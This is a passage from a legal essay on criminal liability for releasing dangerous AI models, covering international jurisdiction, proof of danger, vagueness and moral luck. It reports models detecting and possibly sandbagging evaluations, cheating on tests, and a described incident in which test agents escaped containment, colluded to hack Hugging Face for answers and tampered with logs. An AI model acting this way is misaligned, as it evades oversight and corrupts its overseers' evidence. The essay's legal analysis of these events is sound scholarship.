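The figure is arbitrary, but it has to be high because the ICC deals only with the gravest crimes. The redraft is necessary because the original would probably not cover an engineered pandemic. The Panel's definition of severe damage mentions human life but still requires harm to the environment, and a disease that killed only people might leave the environment largely intact.

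Under the redraft, if national law required the biological weapons test that the chief executive cancelled, her release of the model would be unlawful and the court would not weigh its benefits. If she released the model from a country with no testing rule, the prosecutor would have to prove that she acted wantonly.

The Panel's wording compares the damage with the benefits, so a court would have to decide whether 10,000 deaths were "clearly excessive" in relation to, say, faster drug research. Judges make a similar comparison when an attack on a military target kills civilians, but few people would want a company to make it in peacetime. A better version would count as benefits only the lives saved that would have been lost by waiting for the test.

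"Substantial likelihood" excludes even more. An international tribunal used the same phrase in *Prosecutor v Blaškić* (2004) when deciding how much a commander who orders an attack must know about the crimes that might follow. It held that being aware of some risk, however low, was not enough. An executive who put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000 would certainly fall outside the definition, and one who put it at 10 per cent might too.

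The redraft would clearly cover a release with a 60 per cent chance of killing 10,000 people, but probably not one with a 1 per cent chance of killing 100 million. "Likelihood" refers more plainly to probability than "risk", which let the Colorado judges in *Hall* consider the size of the harm. Drafters worried about unlikely disasters should therefore use "risk" and say expressly that the size of the harm counts.

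The redraft also requires knowledge of a danger that actually exists. Like the American knowing endangerment offences, it would therefore favour a developer that never tested for the danger.

### Who could be tried

The ICC can try only individuals, so it could try the chief executive but not her company. It also normally has jurisdiction only if the crime took place in a member state or the accused is a citizen of one. The United States and China, home to most frontier developers, are not members. Britain and France are, so the court could try Google DeepMind's London staff and staff of the French developer Mistral if the British and French governments accepted the new crime.

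States might not accept a new crime of ecocide. Those that ratified the Rome Statute would not be bound by the amendment automatically, as Opinio Juris' *Skeptical Thoughts on the Proposed Crime of “Ecocide” (That Isn’t)* (2021) points out. The states most likely to commit ecocide would decline it. Governments that hoped to attract AI companies would have the same incentive to decline a crime of creating catastrophic risk.

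Punishing conduct before harm occurs makes territorial jurisdiction harder to establish. In 2018 the court's judges held that they could consider the deportation of Rohingya people from Myanmar, a non-member, because the victims had crossed into Bangladesh, a member. If an AI offence required deaths, deaths in Bangladesh might similarly give the court jurisdiction over a release in California. But an endangerment offence is complete when the developer releases the model, even if nobody has died. The prosecutor could reasonably argue that the release also took place in every country where people could use the model, but judges have not had to rule on that argument.

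The UN Security Council can refer a situation in a non-member state to the International Criminal Court, but the United States and China can veto a referral. The American government has also imposed sanctions on some of the court's elected officials. The sanctions were one reason the court's members moved their 2026 annual meeting from New York to The Hague, according to the court's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026).

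The court must also leave a case to national authorities if they are genuinely dealing with it. If British prosecutors investigated DeepMind honestly and decided that the evidence was too weak, the ICC could not overrule them. It could act if the government blocked the investigation to protect a favoured company, or if the government itself had ordered the release. Such cases are the clearest use for an international offence, since the Rome Statute gives no immunity to presidents or ministers. But a government planning to do either would be unlikely to accept the amendment.

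### What an international offence would add

An ICC offence would add little deterrence by itself. Mehta (2026), in *Criminalising Catastrophe*, describes the court as an under-resourced court of last resort that can take very few cases. In more than two decades it has convicted fewer than twenty people of its main crimes. If an executive thought she had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being convicted there, a 30-year sentence would amount to an expected 11 days in prison. That is a tenth of the expected prison time in the earlier example of a national offence of skipping a test.

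The definition could still help national legislators. Belgium borrowed much of the Panel's wording without waiting for the ICC. A shared definition also makes it easier to prosecute people across borders. According to the Belgian government's site, Belgium.be, Belgium can prosecute ecocide committed abroad only if the country where the damage occurred also treats it as a crime. Many extradition treaties contain a similar condition.

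A treaty requiring countries to prosecute the offence themselves looks more promising. Mehta discusses a proposal to add environmental destruction to a planned convention on crimes against humanity. Countries that joined would have to prevent those crimes and prosecute them in their own courts, so enforcement would not depend on the ICC.

An AI treaty could combine that duty with the EU directive's structure. Each state would have to punish a short list of acts, such as releasing a frontier model without a compulsory test or hiding a dangerous result from regulators, with heavier penalties for knowingly or recklessly risking mass death. States could also agree to prosecute or extradite any suspect found on their territory. Such a treaty would stop a developer from avoiding prosecution just by moving between member states. It would not enable the arrest of an executive who stayed in a country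 outside it, but she would risk arrest if she travelled to a member state.

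## Proving that a deployment was dangerous when no harm occurred

A heavier penalty for risking mass death requires proof that there was a risk. If a release has hurt nobody, the prosecutor has no victims to cite as evidence, and the defence will say that the model was safe. English courts have dealt with this problem for decades in work safety cases, but not in cases about AI models.

### Bacteria in the cooling towers

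Section 3 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to run their businesses without exposing the public to risks to health or safety, "so far as is reasonably practicable". Inspectors found the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease in two cooling towers belonging to London's Science Museum. Nobody had caught the disease, and the museum's trustees argued that the prosecution had not shown any actual risk to the public. In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), the Court of Appeal upheld their conviction. Lord Justice Steyn took "risk" to mean the possibility of danger, so the prosecution did not have to prove that anyone had breathed in the bacteria.

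This puts the offence somewhere between concrete and abstract endangerment. The prosecutor must prove that there were bacteria in the tower, but not that anyone was where the bacteria could reach them. Similarly, for an AI model, the prosecutor would have to prove that it could guide a novice through making a pathogen, but not that anyone had asked it to.

*R v Chargot* (2008) concerned a dumper truck that overturned and killed its driver. Nobody established why it overturned, according to Casemine's *Chargot Limited (t/a Contract Services) and others, R v*. The House of Lords still upheld the convictions of two companies and a director. The prosecutor had to prove only that the companies had exposed the driver to a material risk. The companies then had to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

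In a speech in *Chargot* that the Court of Appeal quoted in *EGS Ltd, R. v* (2009), Lord Hope said that when someone is hurt at work, "the facts will speak for themselves", but when nobody is, the prosecutor has to identify the particular risk and prove how the employer fell short. The risk must also be more than "trivial or fanciful", though it need not be large. Judges consider its size mainly at sentencing. In a legionella case described by 2 Hare Court (2019), a barristers' chambers, nobody disputed that the harm risked was in the most serious category, but the judge still had to grade its likelihood.

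The *EGS* case was about a nine-year-old boy crushed by an electric gate. The trial judge had stopped part of the case because he thought the risk was not foreseeable. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that a danger can exist before anyone appreciates it. The In-House Lawyer's *The future is bright, the future is Tangerine* describes a case about a sweet factory two years later, in which the court ruled slightly more favourably to defendants by accepting that foreseeability is relevant to whether there was a risk at all. But the court also said that employers must "think deliberately about things which are not obvious", and that they can commit the offence without injuring anyone. In 2011 Marks and Spencer was fined £1 million over asbestos in a shop, although nobody had died immediately.

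Danger can be easier to prove than causation, even after a disaster. In 2015, an explosion at a Cheshire wood mill killed four people and destroyed most of the evidence of how it started. In the Court of Appeal case *R v Wood Treatment Ltd & Anor* (2021), both sides accepted that a jury could find that negligence had made an explosion much more likely. The trial judge had withdrawn the manslaughter charges because the experts could not rule out a cause unconnected with that negligence, but charges under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 went ahead.

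### What a quiet year proves

The best precedent for a developer whose model has hurt nobody is *Regina v Porter* (2008). A three-year-old jumped from some playground steps at a private school, injured his head and died after catching MRSA in hospital. The Court of Appeal quashed the headmaster's conviction because the risk was an everyday one. Lord Justice Moses called the absence of earlier accidents "highly relevant", since children had used the steps countless times.

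His reasoning works for playground steps but not for rare disasters. Suppose a juror starts out thinking it equally likely that the steps are harmless or that they cause a serious fall on 1 school day in 1,000. Ten years of school is about 1,900 days. If the steps were dangerous, the chance of no serious fall in that time would be only 15 per cent, so after ten years without one, the juror should put the chance that they are dangerous at about 13 per cent.

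Suppose that a model is either harmless or has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year. Either way, the first year will almost certainly pass without a disaster. If the juror began the year 50 per cent sure that the model was dangerous, they should end it 49.97 per cent sure. It would take about 1,900 such years to reassure the juror as much as the steps did.

A period without harm is evidence against a risk that would cause harm often. If the prosecutor claimed that a popular chatbot gave lethal advice in one conversation in a million, a month without any deaths would nearly refute the claim, assuming that someone would have noticed them. The developer could also cite its earlier models, none of which caused a catastrophe. But companies release new models largely because they can do things the old ones couldn't, so the earlier models' record is weaker evidence that the new one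 is safe.

The prosecutor must still make the jury sure that there was a risk, though not that harm was likely. In the revolver example from *Hall*, nobody doubts that the gun is loaded, but it is difficult to prove that an AI model could have caused harm at all.

### Test results

A dangerous-capability evaluation is the closest equivalent to physical evidence of a hazard. If experts repeat the test, keep full transcripts and check the answers, prosecutors can probably prove beyond reasonable doubt that the model gave accurate instructions under test conditions. They would find it much harder to prove that a novice could follow those instructions.

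In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the biosecurity group Active Site tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. It gave 153 novices tasks similar to those needed to make a virus. Some could use AI models and the rest could use only the internet. About 5 per cent of the first group and 7 per cent of the second completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. The models themselves did well on written biology tests. A defence lawyer would cite this trial. The prosecutor could reply that it used models from mid-2025 and that newer ones are much better, but would ideally have a similar trial of the defendant's own model. That trial would need a control group, because the judge in the W.R. Grace case excluded a medical study partly for lacking one, and the defence could raise the same objection to a capability test.

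Reassuring results have a different weakness, because models can often tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish tests from real use. Given one example of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. A model that recognises a test might hide what it can do, so a pass doesn't prove that the model was safe.

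Models can also cheat on evaluations, which could make them look more capable than they are. This mostly undermines the prosecutor's evidence, whereas test recognition mostly undermines the developer's. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that the evaluation organisation METR found models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. A prosecutor relying on an alarming score would therefore need to show how the model achieved it.

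### Thresholds, forecasts and warnings

A prosecutor can't prove that a model was dangerous just by showing that its developer applied the safeguards tied to a capability threshold, because companies often do so before they are sure that the model has reached it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT Agent two months later, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Such announcements show that the company took the danger seriously, but a risk report that describes what the model did in testing is better evidence that the danger existed.

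Expert forecasts are usually about AI in general. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. These estimates are good evidence that the danger is real, but they wouldn't show that one company's release increased it.

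The effect of disagreement between experts depends on the offence. Suppose the prosecution's expert puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 100 and the defence's expert puts it at 1 in 10,000. Both agree that there was a risk, so in an English work safety case the dispute might matter only to the sentence. If the offence required a "substantial" or "imminent" danger, or a concrete danger as in Italy's article 437-bis, the dispute could lead to an acquittal. A credible expert who thought the model could not help cause a disaster at all would be a problem for the prosecution under any of these laws.

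Internal warnings are most useful for proving what the defendant knew. The law professor Matthew Tokson, quoted in Talk Android's *Could AI creators finally face criminal charges*, thinks a convincing prosecution would probably need documents showing that the company knew of deadly risks and did not take them seriously enough. But an e-mail expressing concern proves only that its writer was concerned, so a demonstration that an expert can repeat in court is much stronger evidence that the deployment was dangerous.

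### Running the cancelled test later

If the chief executive cancelled the biological weapons test, the prosecutor's experts could still run it on a stored copy of the model. This kind of later testing is rarely possible with older kinds of danger. Experts can't, for example, restore a collapsed pier to the state it was in before it fell and measure it.

The copy of the model that the experts test would have to match what the public could use, including the filters, settings and any tools connected to it. The experts would also need many attempts, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If they succeeded only once in 10,000 attempts, the jury would have to decide whether a real attacker would have kept trying that long.

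Methods of drawing out a model's abilities also improve, so experts might find a danger two years later that nobody could have found on release day. Under the reasoning in *EGS*, the danger already existed on release day, though the later sweet factory case gives the defence an argument that an unforeseeable danger was not a risk. For a crime of recklessness, the late discovery would not show what the chief executive knew. If the company had deleted the model, experts could not test it.

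### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. AI agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the test. Two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated. Greenblatt (2026), writing for Redwood, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and that about 700 joined the attack.

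The investigators had an unusual amount of evidence for a near miss. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (Axios, 2026, *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*). Some agents also tried to tamper with logs, so a court would have to ask whether the records were complete. Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Delaware later served a subpoena (Karl Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

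On the published facts, a prosecutor probably could not prove any danger to life. Arnold and Llerena describe "limited monetary harm and no physical injury". They doubt that California's law even required a report, because it would be hard to show that the incident materially increased catastrophic risk. Slabe points out that similar agents could attack a hospital network or a power grid. But the agents in this incident were looking for test answers, and Lord Hope would have required the prosecutor to identify a particular risk to particular kinds of people. Evidence that the agents had gained access to a hospital's systems, or had planned to, would strengthen the prosecution's case.

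Experts also disagree about what the incident means. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) quotes one view that it showed unprecedented autonomy and another that it was "human hubris, not rogue AI". One of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. Even if that is right, a warning shot is evidence about what future systems might do, whereas concrete endangerment concerns the danger on the occasion charged.

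Prosecutors would have a better chance with a computer crime, but they would still need a human defendant or a way to attribute the agents' conduct to the company. Cohen and colleagues think that running a capable hacking model with its safeguards off could support a charge of recklessly causing damage under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and they cite the 1991 case of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread out of control. But this offence also requires intentional access to someone else's computer. Morris intended that access, whereas OpenAI meant to keep its agents contained.

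Britain's basic hacking offence similarly requires intent. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) asks whether the law should also cover the reckless release of a system that can do such damage. A more serious offence covers unauthorised acts that create a significant risk of loss of life, even if the defendant was only reckless about the damage, but the prosecutor must prove the defendant knew the act was unauthorised.

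The most likely individual defendants are the people who approved the test conditions, if they knew that the agents might escape. They had some warning. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* notes that a paper published in May 2026, with co-authors from OpenAI, reported on an earlier model taking the same test. The model succeeded 210 times, but only 120 of these counted, because in the other 90 it used a weakness other than the assigned one. This was a warning that agents might stray from their instructions, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone foresaw an attack on another company, and weaker still that anyone foresaw a death.

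### Making danger easier to prove

Legislators could reduce the prosecutor's burden in several ways, each of which takes some protection away from the accused.

| Remedy | What the prosecutor still has to prove | Cost to the accused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reversed burden on precautions | That the release created a risk | Conviction if the jury is unsure whether the precautions were adequate |
| Reversed burden on danger | The release | Conviction if the jury is unsure whether the model was dangerous |
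| Presumption of danger above a threshold | That the model crossed the threshold | Having to rebut a danger that may never have existed |
| Duty to keep records | Danger, with better evidence | Expense, and creating evidence for the prosecution |
| Abstract offence | The forbidden act, such as skipping a test | Conviction even if the model was certainly harmless |

The first remedy is the English rule from *Chargot*, which would require the developer to prove that its precautions were adequate. Jurors who thought there was a 40 per cent chance that the precautions were adequate would have to convict under this rule, but they would have to acquit if the prosecutor had to prove that the precautions were inadequate.

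The House of Lords considered how far such rules can go in *Sheldrake v DPP* (2004). A man found drunk in charge of a car had to prove that he was not likely to drive it. The judges accepted this, partly because he knew his own plans better than anyone, as Oxford University Press' *Chapter 1 Interactive key cases* explains. In a second appeal decided at the same time, about membership of a banned terrorist group, they refused to put a similar burden on the defendant because an innocent person might be unable to meet it. The first offence carried up to three months in prison and the second up to ten years.

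A frontier developer knows what precautions it took, so requiring it to prove them is fairly reasonable. But it may not know everything its model can do, and proving that a model could never help a murderer is close to impossible. Requiring the developer to prove that its model wasn't dangerous would therefore be much harder to justify, especially if an executive could go to prison for years. The penalties in *Chargot* were lighter. The director was fined £75,000, and CMS's *R v Chargot* notes that he might have faced up to two years in prison under a later law.

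American legislators have less freedom to shift the burden of proof. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that a judge cannot tell jurors to presume an element of a crime and leave the defendant to disprove it. States can sometimes make the defendant prove a separate defence, and they can let jurors infer one fact from another. An American AI law could probably let jurors infer danger from a bad test result, but not require them to.

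For regulatory purposes, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if the developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*). The developer can argue that its model does not pose the relevant risks. This is a sensible way to decide who must do extra testing, but a poor basis for a conviction, since many models above that threshold have harmed nobody. Presuming danger from a bad test result would be fairer, though it would give developers a reason not to test.

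Legislators could remove that incentive by also letting the jury infer danger when a compulsory test is missing. The chief executive could rebut that inference by having independent experts run the test on the stored model. If the model was harmless, the test might cost her company little compared with a trial. But jurors might not believe the result, because models can distort such results by recognising tests.

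Record-keeping duties do not change the burden of proof. METR has called for companies to log incidents of agent misbehaviour and investigate the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Arnold and Llerena say that existing state laws require little more than the date of an incident and a short summary. They want to know how secure the test environment was, how the models differed from public ones, and whether there had been similar incidents. A criminal court would need the same information, plus a preserved copy of the model.

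Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document each decision to reduce safeguards, because a written risk analysis can be an effective defence to a charge of recklessness. A duty to keep these records would help careful companies more than careless ones.

Test records are reliable only if the people who keep them are honest. In *R v St Regis Paper* (2011), a technical manager deliberately falsified a company's pollution records, but the Court of Appeal held that his intent could not be attributed to the company (Corporate Law and Governance, *UK*, 2011). English law has since extended corporate liability to cover a wider range of senior managers, though a technical manager might still not count as one. An AI law would need to make companies liable for false test records regardless of who wrote them, perhaps with a defence for companies that took reasonable steps to prevent falsification.

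## Vagueness and fair notice in crimes of unacceptable risk

A prosecution can fail, even with good evidence that a release was dangerous, if the law didn't let people work out beforehand how much danger was criminal. American judges strike down such laws as *void for vagueness*, because the Constitution forbids the state to take away anyone's liberty without due process. European courts apply a similar but milder rule. Neither rule requires legislators to define a crime by a number, so a ban on dangerous AI releases can be valid, but "unacceptable risk" is probably too vague a standard.

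### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

Under the American vagueness doctrine, a criminal law must be clear enough for ordinary people to tell what it forbids, and it must limit the discretion of the police, prosecutors and juries who enforce it.

In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the US Supreme Court said that the requirement for criminal laws to set guidelines for enforcement was more important than fair notice. Police in California had stopped or arrested Edward Lawson about 15 times in two years under a law that required people wandering the streets to show "credible and reliable" identification. The Court struck the law down because it let each officer decide what counted as credible. An AI law that banned "unacceptable risk" without defining it could create a similar problem. If five developers released equally risky models, a prosecutor could charge only the one whose chief executive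 had criticised the governor.

### Crimes that depend on a matter of degree

*Nash v. United States* (1913) concerned businessmen in the turpentine trade who were convicted of conspiring to restrain competition. The Supreme Court had recently decided that the law banned only unreasonable restraints, and the men argued that they could not have known where a jury would draw the line. Justice Holmes replied that the law is full of cases in which a man's fate depends on correctly estimating "some matter of degree". He pointed out that a killing might be murder, manslaughter or an accident, depending on how dangerous the act was according to common experience. (The Court overturned the convictions anyway, because of faulty jury instructions.)

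Holmes's argument works less well for AI, because jurors have plenty of experience of fast driving and none of releasing frontier models.

In *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery Co.* (1921), the Supreme Court struck down a criminal ban on charging "unjust or unreasonable" prices for necessities because it identified no definite act and gave jurors nothing to measure a price against. The Court distinguished laws like the one in *Nash*, where established legal usage or the subject itself supplied some standard.

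*Johnson v. United States* (2015) is the most important case for offences of risk. Samuel Johnson admitted possessing a gun as a convicted felon. The offence normally carried at most ten years in prison, but the minimum was fifteen if he had three earlier convictions for violent felonies, which included any crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury". One of Johnson's convictions was for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun.

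Judges applying this clause had to imagine an ordinary case of the crime, estimate its risk and decide whether that risk was serious enough. They had to ignore what the defendant had done on the earlier occasion. After trying to explain the clause in four earlier cases, the Supreme Court held it void in *Johnson* because judges had no reliable way to identify the ordinary case and did not know how much risk was required.

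The government had warned that this would threaten dozens of other laws that use phrases such as "substantial risk". Justice Scalia answered that almost all of those laws apply the phrases to what a particular defendant did on a particular occasion, and that the Court did not doubt that laws of that kind were generally valid.

An offence of recklessly releasing a dangerous model should therefore survive a vagueness challenge if the jury considers the actual model, its safeguards and the circumstances of its release. But legislators could recreate the *Johnson* problem by banning models "of a type that presents a serious risk". A court would then have to imagine an ordinary use of a model that millions of people use for purposes ranging from homework to chemistry.

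### The European standard

Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids punishing people for something that was not a crime when they did it. The European Court of Human Rights also takes it to require that the law define crimes clearly enough for people to foresee, with legal advice if necessary, what could get them convicted.

The defendants in *R v Misra and Srivastava* (2004) challenged gross negligence manslaughter under this rule. They were two hospital doctors in Southampton who failed to recognise that Sean Phillips, a 31-year-old recovering from knee surgery, had a serious infection, and he died. After their convictions, they argued that the offence was circular because it required jurors to convict if they thought the negligence was bad enough to be a crime.

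The Court of Appeal rejected the argument. It held that jurors decide as a matter of fact whether the negligence was gross, and if it was, the conduct is criminal. They don't separately decide what the law should forbid. The court accepted that a conviction would be unsafe if judges had to guess at the ingredients of an offence, but said that article 7 requires "sufficient rather than absolute certainty". It also clarified the offence by confirming that the risk must be of death, not just serious injury.

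Courts are less sympathetic to businesses that complain of vague laws. In *Cantoni v France* (1996), a supermarket manager had been convicted of selling medicines without being a pharmacist, although French courts had disagreed over whether products such as vitamin C counted as medicines. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation, partly because people in business can be expected to take special care in assessing legal risks. A frontier developer with a legal department and a team of biologists would struggle to argue that it was entitled to a clearer law than the supermarket manager was.

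### Four draft offences

The table applies these standards to four possible AI crimes, worded as a legislator might first propose them.

| Draft offence | What it leaves open | Likely result in an American court |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Creating unacceptable AI risk" | The forbidden act, the amount of risk and the mental element | Void unless the statute defines the phrase |
| "Reckless release that risks mass death" | How likely the deaths must be, and how many | Valid, with arguments over borderline cases |
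| "Release after crossing a published threshold" | Whose threshold, and how to measure it | Valid if the statute settles both |
| "Release without the required test" | What counts as a new release and a complete test | Valid |

The first draft resembles the law on grocery prices. "Creating" a risk might include training a model, publishing a research paper or selling chips, and people disagree deeply about which AI risks are acceptable. The phrase would be harmless as a heading above a list of banned acts. The EU's AI Act, which is often said to ban "unacceptable" risks, specifies the banned practices one by one.

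The second draft names an act and requires awareness of the risk, but it leaves unclear what makes a risk substantial. An executive who saw a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths could fairly say that she did not know whether the offence covered her. An executive who saw a 10 per cent chance could not fairly say this, and American courts usually reject vagueness claims from people whose own conduct is plainly covered. Legislators could reduce the uncertainty by replacing "mass death" with a figure, such as the "more than 50" deaths or serious injuries in California's law. They should also expect developers who publish a model's weights to argue that publication is speech, because courts apply the vagueness doctrine more strictly to laws that restrict speech.

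The third draft's apparent precision depends on how the model is tested. Suppose a regulator sets the threshold at 50 per cent on a test with 200 questions. A model whose true success rate is exactly 50 per cent would score between about 43 and 57 per cent on 19 runs out of 20, so a developer could run the test several times and report only a score of 47 per cent. The law would have to specify the number of runs, how to combine their results and which version of the model to test. If "published" included thresholds in companies' own policies, a developer could avoid the crime by raising its threshold before the release, while a more cautious rival could be prosecuted for releasing an equally capable model.

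The fourth draft gives the clearest notice to the chief executive who cancelled the biological weapons test. But developers update their models often. If every weekly update counted as a release, a company that tested only major versions would break the law about 50 times a year, and prosecutors could choose when to charge it. A vagueness challenge would fail because the words are clear, but the prosecutors' discretion would be as worrying as the discretion in *Kolender*. Legislators could avoid this by requiring a new test only after a stated amount of further training or a specified change to the safeguards.

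### Clear wording and unsettled science

Suppose a law makes it a crime to knowingly release a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The wording is clear, but experts may disagree about whether a particular model can do this. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a law is vague if it is unclear what fact the prosecutor has to prove, not if that fact is sometimes hard to prove. The requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt addresses the second problem.

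Jurors who cannot choose between two credible experts should acquit. That protects a developer at trial, but it helps much less before a release, when the developer has to predict which experts a jury will believe. The Supreme Court addressed this problem in *Colautti v. Franklin* (1979), which concerned a Pennsylvania law under which doctors could be prosecuted for failing to protect a fetus that "may be viable". The Court found the law vague, and thought the danger was worse because doctors often disagreed about viability and could be punished for an honest mistake.

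"Suitable safeguards" is harder to defend against a vagueness challenge than "can guide a novice". In March, a filter might resist every known method of extracting information about pathogens, then fail in May when a researcher tries a new one. Two experts could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the filter was suitable in March, because one thinks safeguards should leave a margin for attacks that nobody has invented yet. The uncertainty is partly about the legal standard itself, so *Williams* is a weaker answer to the challenge.

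### The objections to article 437-bis

Italy's new crime of omitting AI safety measures that are "suitable" to prevent malfunctions raises this question. Meta argued in its July 2026 submission to parliament that the draft breached the Italian constitution and article 7 because it referred to no technical standards and offered no *safe harbour*, a set of steps that would guarantee protection from prosecution. Judges would decide afterwards which measures had been suitable, and two courts could reach opposite conclusions about the same technology. Meta also complained that the separate crime of "altering" a system was undefined and might cover routine software updates.

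Meta has an obvious interest in a narrower crime, but some independent lawyers had related concerns. Unione Camere Penali Italiane, the national union of criminal defence lawyers, accepted the aim of the offence in its public statement *Decreto attuativo della legge sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2026). But it found it unclear whom "professional use" covered, and wondered whether the term might include lawyers who used AI in their own work. In *I contenuti penali della legge sull'intelligenza artificiale*, Picotti traced the problem to the 2025 law requiring the government to create the offence, because he thought that law gave no clear guiding criteria. He also objected to relying on new crimes and heavier sentences, arguing that criminal law should be a last resort.

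Decode39's *AI, Italy goes criminal* reported another complaint, from industry observers who feared that companies would face prosecution before the technical standards and guidance under the AI Act were settled. The crime took effect 14 months before the postponed EU duties for high-risk systems are due to apply. This gap matters mainly if judges read the disputed word *previste* loosely enough to cover measures the AI Act does not prescribe.

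The government had set out its main defence in its June explanatory report to the Italian Senate, before these objections arrived. The government said that limiting negligence liability to gross negligence made the crime proportionate, because only glaring failures of care would be punished.

This is a good answer to the fear that engineers will go to prison for small mistakes, and *Misra* suggests that gross negligence is a clear enough standard. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about fair notice. The 2017 medical law the government used as its model gives doctors some protection for following officially published treatment guidelines. Developers of high-risk AI systems had no comparable finished standards when the crime took effect. Rinaldini thinks even the most diligent company may struggle to foresee the effects of a complex system while standards are changing so fast.

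The report also describes the alteration offence as aimed at outsiders without lawful control of the system, which partly answers the complaint about updates. According to Rinaldini, the government changed the text before final approval in August, giving professional users a separate rule about intentionally omitting human oversight. The change narrows the lawyers' concern but does not define a professional user.

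Italian precedent could support either striking down article 437-bis or upholding it. In 1981 the Constitutional Court struck down the crime of *plagio*, subjecting someone totally to one's own will, because nobody could reliably verify that it had happened. Capability tests are imperfect, but experts can at least repeat them. In 1996 the same court upheld a duty to minimise workplace noise because it interpreted the duty as requiring only the measures generally used in the industry concerned. Judges could uphold article 437-bis in the same way. But in an industry with only a few leading companies, that interpretation would let developers lower the standard by all omitting the same safeguard.

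### Giving developers clearer warning

Legislators often try to cure vagueness by requiring knowledge. In *Boyce Motor Lines v. United States* (1952), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that lorries carrying explosives or inflammable liquids must avoid tunnels "so far as practicable". The case concerned a company whose load had exploded in a tunnel between New York and New Jersey, injuring about 60 people. The Court upheld the rule partly because the company could be convicted only if it knew a safer practicable route existed, or had deliberately avoided finding out. It also saw nothing unfair in making someone who goes "perilously close" to forbidden conduct take the risk of crossing the line.

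A knowledge requirement does not fix every vague draft. If the offence is knowingly creating "unacceptable AI risk", the executive still has to guess which risks are unacceptable. A knowledge requirement works much better when it applies to a definite fact, such as the result of a test or the absence of one.

Published standards can give developers fair notice without turning the law into a rigid checklist. Under Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, breaking an officially approved code of practice is not itself a crime. But if an employer is prosecuted and did not follow a relevant part of the code, the court treats the breach of duty as proved unless the employer shows that it complied in some other way. An AI law could adopt this approach, using the version of the code in force on the day of release. Developers would know one way to comply and could still use a better one,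 though if prosecuted they would have to show that it met the legal duty.

Where no standard exists, a developer could ask for an advance ruling. American companies can ask the Department of Justice whether a planned deal would break the law against bribing foreign officials, and the department must reply within 30 days. A favourable opinion creates a presumption that the deal is legal, which prosecutors can rebut. Companies have obtained fewer than 100 of these opinions since 1980, probably in part because they don't like describing their doubts to prosecutors. An AI developer might be more willing to ask a technical regulator, especially if it had to show the regulator its test results anyway.

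An offence gives the clearest notice when it requires a prior warning. The regulator tells a developer in writing that a particular model is dangerous and what must change, and the developer commits a crime if it keeps offering the model without making the change. This works only while the developer can still withdraw the model. It also would not cover the original release by the executive who cancelled the test, unless officials had warned her first.

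## Whether resulting harm should increase the punishment

Suppose two chief executives, Ames and Burke, each cancel the compulsory biological weapons test and release their models. The models are equally capable, and both women think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster. A group uses Ames's model to make a pathogen that kills fifty people. Nobody tries anything similar with Burke's. Prosecutors could charge both women with skipping the test but only Ames with homicide, which could add many years to her sentence. Yet both made the same decision for the same reasons, and the outcomes differed only because of what strangers chose to do.

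### Moral luck

Philosophers call this puzzle *moral luck*. Bernard Williams coined the phrase for a 1976 symposium with Thomas Nagel. In Williams's example, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will probably feel far worse than a passer-by who saw the accident, and most people would think badly of him if he didn't. Williams called the driver's feeling *agent-regret*.

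Nagel imagined a driver who is slightly at fault because he has not had his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he can't stop in time, he will blame himself for the death, whereas if no child appears, he has only been a little careless. People generally believe that nobody deserves blame for things outside their control, but they blame the driver much more if he kills the child. Nagel saw no easy way to resolve this conflict, because luck also affects the situations people face and even their characters.

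A third chief executive, Cole, would have cancelled the test if her model had been late. The model was early, so she ran the test, and no court would punish her for what she might have done. Cole was lucky in her circumstances, whereas the dispute about sentencing is over luck in how things turn out, which is the only kind Burke had.

### The case for equal punishment

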